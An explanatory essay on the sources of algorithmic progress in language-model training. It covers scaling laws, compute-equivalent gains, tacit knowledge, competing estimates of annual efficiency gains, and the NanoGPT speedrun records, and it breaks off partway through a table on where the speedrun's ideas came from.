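# Sources of algorithmic progress in AI, and how algorithmic knowledge is recorded and transferred

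## Algorithmic progress and the forms in which its knowledge is kept

Algorithmic progress is the part of AI's improvement that comes from better methods rather than from more or faster hardware. An example is finding a way to train a model to the same standard with half the computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months.

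The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay, uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms in the narrow sense. But choosing and cleaning text is also a method that people learn and can write down or keep to themselves.

A better method is also knowledge that somebody has to hold. If the people who found it pass it on, the next team can start from there; otherwise that team has to rediscover it or do without it.

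### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers. A model can have from a few million to many billions of them. The architecture determines how the model combines those numbers with the text. Two architectures matter most for the history of the field. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed summary of what came before. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, gives each position direct access to all the earlier tokens in its window, and most language models since have used some version of it.

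Training begins with random parameters. The model predicts the next token at many places in a batch of text, and the training program compares its predictions with the actual next tokens. The program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the places. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 3.0 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 5%.

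The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The optimizer is the rule that uses these results to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the oldest optimizer in common use, changes each parameter in proportion to its calculated effect on the loss. Adam, long the usual choice for language models, also adjusts the size of each parameter's step based on its recent history. A setting called the learning rate scales all the steps, and a schedule raises and lowers it over the run. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this loop many thousands of times. Fine-tuning then uses far less data to bring out particular skills or ways of responding. Researchers call the whole set of decisions (architecture, optimizer, data, schedule, settings) the training recipe.

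Researchers measure a model's validation loss on text kept out of training. The loss never falls to zero, because text can't be predicted perfectly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate the lowest achievable loss at 1.9 for the web text they used, and list estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for other data. Losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

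Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The standard approximation for the FLOP used in a training run is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the corrections. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

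A scaling law is a formula fitted to the regular fall in loss as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues used the form L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, E is the floor that the loss approaches, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls toward the floor. They found α = 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. At these values, ten times more compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's loss above the floor and about 14% of the LSTM's, and the difference compounds with every further tenfold increase.

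### The compute-equivalent gain

If a new optimizer lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.9, it is hard to tell how large that improvement is or how it compares with a gain of five percentage points on a mathematics test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted each improvement into the increase in training compute that would produce the same gain, because more training compute generally improves performance. They called this measure the compute-equivalent gain.

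Gundlach and colleagues define a new method's gain relative to an old method that uses compute C. If the new method matches the old method's performance with compute C/f(C), the gain is f(C).

In an invented example, the old method trains the model above, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, to a loss of 3.0 using 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With the new optimizer, a model of about 580 million parameters reaches the same loss after about 11.5 billion tokens, using 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a third of the compute, so the gain is 3. The team can stop there and use less compute, or it can still use the full 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the gain stays at 3, the full run with the new method performs as well as a run of 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the old one. Forecasters call that larger number "effective compute".

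The "if" is important, because the gain can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared their Transformer with their LSTM at two levels of performance. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At 2.5 above the floor, which takes a bigger budget to reach, it needed 29 times as much. That is what the two exponents would lead one to expect. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, and no single multiplier describes it: anyone who quotes a gain has to give the compute, or the performance, at which it holds. (The largest Transformer in these runs had 29 million parameters, so figures for modern budgets rest on extrapolation.)

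Researchers usually measure the gain from one component by running an ablation. They remove or revert that component in a working recipe, train again and compare the results.

The measure's result depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues applied it to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences, and got a gain above 3,900 for following instructions but no gain on many standard language tests. They worked from other people's published results and say they have no great confidence in any individual figure. The measure also leaves out any change that doesn't affect the FLOP count, even if it reduces what a team pays to rent chips by the hour. Some such changes make a run less likely to fail, and others, such as the attention program FlashAttention, finish the same arithmetic sooner.

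### Papers, code, logs, weights and people

Most outsiders learn about a new method from a research paper, which usually gives the idea, the reasons for it, a comparison with earlier methods and the main settings. But a paper is a poor manual. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, scientists write for peers who already know a good deal, and they routinely leave out details of implementation. Some omissions hamper the study of progress. Gundlach and colleagues could not establish what rule the developers of many historical models had followed in dividing their compute between parameters and data, and Epoch AI's essay notes that the training compute of many models is unknown.

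It is harder to be vague in code than in prose. An author can write only that the learning rate followed a cosine curve, but a programmer has to specify the length of the warm-up and the rate at which the decay ends. In the LSTM runs of Gundlach and colleagues, the warm-up took 10% of the run and the decay ended at 10% of the peak rate. Code rarely includes the reasons for such values or the alternatives that somebody tried first. The data may also be missing, in which case an outsider has the exact procedure but no data to run it on.

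Unlike either of these, training logs show what happened during training. Software records the loss, the learning rate and any errors as the run proceeds, and engineers sometimes add notes. Logs keep the failures and repairs in order. A newcomer can also check a new run against them. If its loss at step 5,000 is far above the logged loss, something is wrong. But a log covers one run on one set of machines, and it doesn't explain why an engineer lowered the learning rate unless the engineer noted the reason.

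Model weights are the product of the entire recipe, and anyone who has them, along with the architecture, can run the model or train it further. But the recipe can't ordinarily be read from the weights, which don't include the optimizer settings or the abandoned attempts. Developers can also transfer a model's abilities without knowing how it was trained, through distillation, in which they train another model on its outputs. This can take far less compute than training the original. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, a compressed copy of Google's language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities using about 3% of its training compute.

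The rest of this knowledge is in researchers' memories. They remember which ideas failed and roughly why, which published results they distrust, and what a healthy training run looks like in its first hour. This is the richest store of knowledge but also the most awkward, because outsiders cannot inspect it, sharing it takes up the researcher's time, and it leaves with the researcher.

### Tacit knowledge

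Philosophers and sociologists use Michael Polanyi's term, tacit knowledge, for know-how that is missing from the written record. Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, contrasted it with explicit knowledge, which others can use without its author. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from skills such as cycling and swimming. A person can know how to stay upright on a bicycle with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how balancing works. In Polanyi's account, the cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and knows those acts only through what they contribute to it. Attending to them one by one spoils the performance. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell."

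Polanyi argued that even when one person teaches another to ride a bicycle, the instruction leaves a gap. The pupil closes it by intelligent effort, and in doing so discovers what the teacher could not tell. A training recipe can leave the same kind of gap, even when its authors have tried to be complete.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began by studying how laboratories copied a new type of laser, thought that Polanyi had treated several kinds of tacit knowledge as one. Collins (2010) distinguishes three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.

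**Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says it is tacit "for no deep reason": the holder is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. An example in model training would be a team that halved its learning rate after a crash but left this out of its paper, where one sentence would have made it explicit. Since Collins counts secrets, much of what commercial laboratories withhold belongs here too.

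**Somatic** tacit knowledge is a physical skill that a person has but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. A fair counterpart in model training is the skill of an engineer who has watched a hundred loss curves and can tell whether a wobble will pass, but cannot give a rule for it. Choosing training settings takes a similar feel. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD once the batch size went over 128. They add that researchers long thought SGD inherently inferior for Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

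**Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by living in that community. Collins's examples are the rules of language and the understanding that lets a cyclist cope with traffic. Machine learning researchers have their own habits about what counts as a fair comparison. The published LSTM recipe that Gundlach and colleagues followed included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They set dropout to zero, as Transformer researchers commonly do with web-scale data, and the LSTM improved materially. The new setting is easy to write down, but the judgment of when a departure from the old recipe makes a baseline fairer, and when it would be cheating, is harder to record.

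Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but that nobody can do so with collective tacit knowledge as far as anyone can foresee. His example is bicycle balance. Polanyi gave a formula relating the curve a rider must steer to speed and angle of tilt, and although no human could ride by it, a robot might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's ability is a fact about the task, and that it would be strange if this made a human cyclist's knowledge any less tacit. The objection seems right as philosophy of knowledge, but the task is what matters for whether a method can survive without its inventors, so Collins's distinction is more useful for that question.

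All three kinds of knowledge usually occur together, and they feel the same to a person who lacks them, because in each case that person has to talk to somebody who knows. A failed attempt to copy a result therefore does not show which kind was missing. If one more file or sentence fixes the problem, the missing knowledge was probably relational.

Li and colleagues apply Collins's three terms to software that rebuilds results from papers, and they change the meanings somewhat. They use "relational" for what the software can recover from the code of related papers, "somatic" for what it learns by running its own code and reading the errors, and "collective" for what it can infer from many implementations across a field. All three kinds are recoverable under these definitions, including collective knowledge, which Collins thinks nobody can yet make explicit. The definitions leave out well-kept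 secrets, which are plainly relational for Collins, because the code of related papers doesn't contain them.

With this vocabulary, we can ask whether an improvement was invented on the spot, adapted from earlier work, or imported unchanged; what the people involved wrote down, and in which form; and who could then reuse it. A former colleague who can call the inventor is in a very different position from a stranger with a paper, or from an AI system with a paper and a code repository. The question of who can reuse a method has the most direct bearing on forecasts, because a method that strangers can reuse gives its inventors only a short lead.

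## Language model pretraining from 2012 to 2023: which changes produced the gains

The estimate that required compute halves about every eight months comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They based it on existing test results and ran no training experiments. They collected scores for more than 400 language models on three texts that researchers had used for years, two of them from Wikipedia. Their method also needs each model's publication date, number of parameters and training set size, which they had for 231 of the models.

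The method starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the loss from having too few training tokens (D). Ho and colleagues then multiply N and D each by a factor that grows at its own constant rate over time, so a parameter or a token counts for more in a 2020 model than in a 2015 model. A computer search finds the rates that best fit the results. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every three years and effective data every year, effective compute would double every nine months.

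"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, using its preferred formula, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3 to 1.8 times a year). After a recalculation with updated data, Epoch AI now reports an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year around the same central estimate, usually rounded to 3. This interval is too wide to support a claim much more precise than "several times a year".

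Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave the other famous number, a total gain of about 22,000 times. (Later papers give the period as 2012–2023. The gain equals 14.4 halvings of the compute required, or one every seven and a half months from 2014 and one every nine months from 2012.) Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, and Ho and colleagues credit it with 60–95% of the improvement in performance. They also warn that they did not observe a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, anywhere in their data.

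A regression on dates can't show which inventions produced the gains. Ho and colleagues did include a separate term for the Transformer, and in the March 2024 version of their paper they estimated its gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They recommended experiments for any finer breakdown.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran those experiments. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a high loss (the model assigns the correct token a probability of about 0.5%), but it was the best that every altered version could reach.

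| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's main operation, not after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 |
| SGD to AdamW (a variant of Adam) | Optimizer | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | The non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17 |
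| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | A simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| One learning-rate schedule to another | Raises and lowers the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Every one of these is standard equipment, and several have well-known papers of their own. None reaches a factor of two.

The changes produced a smaller gain together than their separate results would suggest. Forecasters usually assume that efficiency gains multiply, so that a twofold gain and a threefold gain together make a sixfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the components (activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule) returned to early practice. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but they measured 1.33 times. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains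 multiply to 21.7 times, and they measured 7.9 times.

They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because nothing around it would fit, so measuring the progress of engines by making that swap would overstate it. This seems plausible, since the people who developed each component tuned it alongside the others. But the size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives a gap of 2.7 between the Retro and modern Transformers, which isn't so far below 3.55.

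Three other changes were too awkward to test on tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for estimates in the literature. They found gains of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about 1.7 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most 3 times from better data. They left the last two out of their totals as too uncertain. Even with everything counted, they get a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, far short of 22,000.

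### Why a gain can grow with compute

The missing factor might come from scale-dependent improvements. Two power laws are enough to show how these work. Write the old method's loss as L − E = A₁·C₁^(−α₁) and the new method's as L − E = A₂·C₂^(−α₂). To find the gain at equal performance, set the two right-hand sides equal and solve for the new method's compute:

C₂ = (A₂/A₁)^(1/α₂) · C₁^(α₁/α₂)

The gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

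C₁/C₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) · C₁^(1 − α₁/α₂)

The first factor is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, C₁ is raised to the power zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain rises without limit as budgets grow.

With the fitted exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or 1.9. This agrees with the measured increase in the advantage from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7. Between those two levels of performance the LSTM's budget rises about 98 times, and 98^0.28 is 3.6. The formula also implies that the fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOP. If the curves hold at budgets that small, the LSTM would do better below the crossing, and a researcher working there would have rejected the Transformer after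 trying it.

The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and swapping SGD for AdamW also made little difference to the exponent. This suggests that the components in the table shift the scaling curve with little effect on its exponent, while the change of architecture does alter the exponent. Some earlier studies found almost identical exponents across architectures, but Droppo and Elibol (2021) found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs on speech.

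### The Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to a published rule. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula that put most of any extra compute into model size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as only C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, and demonstrated this with a model they named Chinchilla.

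The two rules divide the same compute very differently between model size and training data. For a budget of 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule, as written out by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. Their version of the Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's scaling law predicts a loss 0.43 above the irreducible minimum for the Kaplan model and 0.32 above it for the Chinchilla model. A Chinchilla-style run could have matched the Kaplan model with about a seventh of the compute.

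The same calculation gives a gain of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 3.4 at 10²² FLOP. This gain also grows with scale, even though no exponent in the scaling law has changed, because the rule the developer stopped following gets worse as budgets rise. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to using small test models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and using a fixed-length warm-up.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests two reasons the mistake in Kaplan's widely read formula lasted two years: it made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs. The case shows a limit of written records, since Kaplan's paper was complete enough for anyone to follow, but people used its formula at training budgets where nobody had checked it.

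### Adding up to 3,360

To compare their results with the historical trend, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute that notable models used in each year. By 2017, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 77-fold. By 2023, the gains they can account for reach 3,360-fold relative to an LSTM. That total comes from multiplying a factor of 352 for moving to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction, and about 2.6 for everything else, including mixture-of-experts.

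They attribute 88% of the total gain to the two scale-dependent changes. The Transformer alone accounts for 72%. Since the factors multiply, the shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithm of the total gain, 3,360, is 3.53. The logarithms of the factors for the two changes, 352 for the Transformer and 3.7 for the other, are 2.55 and 0.57, which sum to 3.12, or 88% of 3.53.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023, and that figure is still in the abstract in the programme of ICML, a large machine learning conference. The revision halves the total but barely changes the share from the two large changes, which was 89% before. It also widens the gap to the 22,000-fold estimate from a factor of about 3 to about 6.5. Better tokenizers and data could account for most of that gap if the uncertain estimates of their effects are right.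 But the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, so even a close match would have been weak confirmation.

The total of 3,360 is an extrapolation from small experiments. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips of a 2017 design. The fits are very good within that range. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the total falls to 485 if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller than they measured, and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger, even when they hold the curve to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, calls the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude "heroic", though he gives the general argument quite a bit of weight.

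The LSTM baseline may also be poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that undiscovered settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. The exact total looks uncertain, but the direction of the result looks fairly safe, because most of the 2023 total comes from the two scale-dependent changes in all their sensitivity tests.

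Their treatment of mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2 may even understate the case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies that both found gains growing with compute, although their estimates of the size can't both be right. One found a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20 times at only 10²⁰.

### Progress relative to what?

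Because algorithmic gains can depend on scale, any annual rate of progress depends on the method chosen as the reference. Suppose a developer adopted the Transformer in 2017, never changed it again, and multiplied its training compute by 4.1 each year, the average growth for notable models. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. The developer's algorithmic progress would therefore measure 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7 times a year, relative to an LSTM, but there would be no progress relative to its first Transformer.

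Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what forecasters need if they want to know how quickly researchers find new methods. A trend measured from an old starting point produces a figure closer to the first.

Byrnes thinks that Ho and colleagues' eight-month figure is mostly an artifact of this kind. One reader objected in the comments that the regression should in principle be able to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, because the data include many models trained after 2018 at different dates and budgets. That is true in principle, but budgets and dates rose together, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and Ho and colleagues list this among their own limitations. They also tried versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted almost as well as the version they chose, so the old data can't settle whether Byrnes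 is right.

Drawing on the first version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought contrasts an estimated gain of 21,400 times from 2017 to 2025 with a gain of 155 times if compute budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time would then be about 13 months rather than about 7. The latest version of the paper doesn't repeat the 155, so that figure is only a rough guide. Most of the smaller gain again comes from the one-off switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and without that switch progress at fixed compute would be much slower still.

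Google published the Transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule, so a university group and a large company could learn of them on the same day. The company gained far more from them because it trained at a scale where they mattered. Forethought's article argues that large budgets also make methods that depend on scale easier to find. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at current budgets that somebody would soon notice. If that is right, keeping such a method secret gives the least protection against rivals with the most compute.

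### Better data

All the results so far concern loss on a fixed body of text. Most users care more about whether a model can answer questions or write code, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the choice of training data matters more for this than any of the components above. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2, although he considers their architectures and training methods practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to the tasks used to test models. As further evidence, Millidge cites the revenues of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which are about $1 billion each and, as far as he can tell, come mostly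 from AI laboratories.

Those facts are only suggestive. To measure where the improvement comes from, Millidge proposed training both an old and a new recipe on old data and on new data, with the same compute each time.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since run an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public collection of text and an openly published model recipe, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages from scrapes of the whole web that a trained classifier judged most likely to improve a model. They trained models on combinations of recipe and data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

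At the largest budget, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.51 times and 1.24 times per year. Together they gave 1.57 times per year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give. Patel and Han describe the effects as mostly independent because a simple sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That may well be true of scores, but the compute savings evidently don't multiply, and in this respect their result resembles Gundlach's.

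Their finding contradicts Gundlach's less than the title suggests. The period they study begins in 2019, after the Transformer had become the standard architecture, so it leaves out the largest change. Training on data that resembles the questions in their test also raises scores, but it only slightly affects loss on a fixed text. One of Gundlach's co-authors made a similar point in a reply to Millidge's post, saying that the Gundlach method measures savings in terms of loss and that its results don't show how much data contributed to abilities in general.

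Patel and Han suspect that data may matter less in large models, though the question remains open. A small model has little capacity, so every poor page displaces something useful, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also shrinks the supply of text, which forces developers to train on the same text repeatedly. According to a paper cited by Forethought, the best policy with enough compute is not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they let people train very large models without breakdowns, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot detect.

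This experiment was possible only because somebody had released both the recipe and the text for each year. Companies publish much less about their private data, so outsiders who read a paper on a new architecture may be learning about only the smaller part of the improvement.

### The competing annual rates

Since 2024 other researchers have estimated rates from about 1.3 to 20 times a year. Some of the disagreement is statistical. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 note that this is false and biases the estimate, because the quality of a laboratory's methods tends to be correlated with its compute budget. The bias could run in either direction, but according to Epoch AI's essay the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his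 own paper. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) later still estimated a rate of 3 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

Newer studies mostly measure progress with benchmarks instead of loss, and they find higher rates. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and a different group of colleagues placed many benchmarks on a common scale of capability and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level was falling. Their main method gave a sixfold reduction per year, with factors from 2 to 50 for different families of models, and two alternative methods gave factors of 10 and 20. In a study for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, Aaron Scher picked levels of capability and tracked the models that reached them with the least compute. The median result was a 16-fold reduction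 per year, and the team's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Methods that fit a trend to the models using the least compute for their performance rely on very few data points, so they can give absurd results. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Ho's best guess is now about 10 times a year for all training, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He says this estimate could easily change.

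Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that new ideas shift the curve between money and performance about fourfold a year, including better ways of running a model on the hardware. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, finds this hard to believe as a long-run rate, since it would compound to 16,000-fold in seven years. One commenter noted that Amodei offered the figure as a guess about the present. Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buy more chips, and drop to 40% because the larger cluster spends more time on communication. If its engineers then get back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at full value should record none. Another commenter collected figures consistent with this, showing that large training runs from 2019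 to 2025 used between 30% and 55% of peak speed, with no strong upward trend.

Byrnes sorts progress into five kinds: the learning algorithm itself, techniques for handling long texts, optimization for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as training on human preferences that don't reduce neatly to efficiency. For the learning algorithm he allows perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, beyond the Transformer and Chinchilla, or about 30% a year. The evidence for that is thin. He took it largely from Gundlach and colleagues and then added allowances for newer tricks, after a commenter listed over a dozen methods that their experiments had left out. (One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that most of these came after the period they studied, which ends in mid-2023.)

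Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open training program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight newer chips, for $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or by half every nine months. This fall is in dollars, so it includes cheaper hardware and is weaker support for Ho's trend than the similar rate suggests. Byrnes suggests that it might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from optimization and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600. Nobody has tested the split, though it could be tested because the program is public.

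| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 (later interval 1.5–64) | Pretraining compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1 (3,360 over 11 years) | The same relative to an LSTM, at the budgets of each year |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Pretraining compute for a given benchmark score, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 |
| Byrnes | about 1.3 | The learning algorithm alone since 2018, without Chinchilla or data |
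| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 (2–40) | Training compute for a given capability, mostly pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (2–50) | Training compute for a given place on a combined benchmark scale |
| Scher | 16 (overall guess 20) | Training compute of the cheapest models at a given capability |
| Ho's guess in Epoch AI's essay | 10 (2–50) | All training compute, including later stages |
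| Amodei | about 4 | Cost for a given performance, including better use of hardware |
| Nanochat | about 2.5 | Dollars to match GPT-2, including cheaper hardware |

The low rates come from controlled experiments on small models, and the high ones come from comparisons of released models, which also benefit from private data, later training stages and sometimes distillation, so all the rates can be roughly right. Forecasters usually multiply a rate by the expected growth in compute. Doing this with Gundlach's 2.1 could count that growth twice, because the figure already includes it. If training budgets stopped rising, most of the 2.1 would disappear, whereas gains from better-chosen text might continue.

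## The NanoGPT speedrun: a public record of each successful change

The estimates in the previous section come mostly from models whose developers changed many things at once and published only some of them. The NanoGPT speedrun is far smaller but much better documented. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, started it in 2024 as an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest possible time. Contestants modify the current record holder's program and publish the new version if it is faster, so the competition's history is a list of improvements with a time next to each.

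### The rules

The first program on the list is Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It needed 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips and 10 billion tokens to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Contestants must reach the same loss on the same hardware.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets few other conditions. Contestants may not alter the training or test text. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. Since early 2025 they may not use extra compiler settings, which save a few seconds of training but can make compilation take more than half an hour. They may change anything else, including the architecture, the optimizer and the number of training steps.

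A record normally comes with the full code, a training log and a short description. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026), for example, attributes 5.1 seconds of its 5.6-second saving to a new way of representing pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the other 0.5 to fixing a bug introduced by an earlier record. The new version trains for 1,600 steps instead of 1,765. Contestants can save time by making each step faster or by lowering the loss enough that fewer steps are needed.

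Anyone who rents the right machine can download the record holder's program and run it with a few commands, so nearly all the knowledge needed to repeat a record is explicit. Jordan's list does have gaps, such as the missing log for the Muon optimizer, which was later used to train very large models.

### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

Contestants set the first 20 records in under eight months and cut the training time to 2.99 minutes, a 15-fold gain. The time stayed close to three minutes until July 2025, then fell to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, 31 times faster than at the start. By then, 36 contributors had set 77 records.

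In late May 2026, three Yale students submitted a change that cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), which one of them wrote under the name djdumpling. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated research system produced a faster version two weeks later. Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), a copy of a post by Yiping Wang, gives its time as 77.34 seconds, against a previous record of 79.7. That time would make the total speedup about 35-fold.

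The same program runs at different speeds on different machines, so the maintainer calculates each new official time by subtracting the measured improvement from the previous record. In one case, a contestant measured the old program at 86.74 seconds and the new one at 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official record of 86.10, making the new record 85.58. The Yale students' baseline took 85.9 seconds on the H100 chips they rented, about four seconds more than the official time. That gap hardly matters to a 31-fold gain, but it is larger than most of the recent improvements.

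### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records by provenance (where an idea came from) and depth (how non-obvious it was). The combined speedups by provenance were as follows:

| Provenance | Meaning | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | The contestant applied a technique directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a fast program for attention | 6.7 |
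| Adapted | The contestant modified earlier work significantly | Skip connections in a pattern from U-net, an image network | 3.0 |
| Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | Muon, Paired Head Attention | 1.6 |

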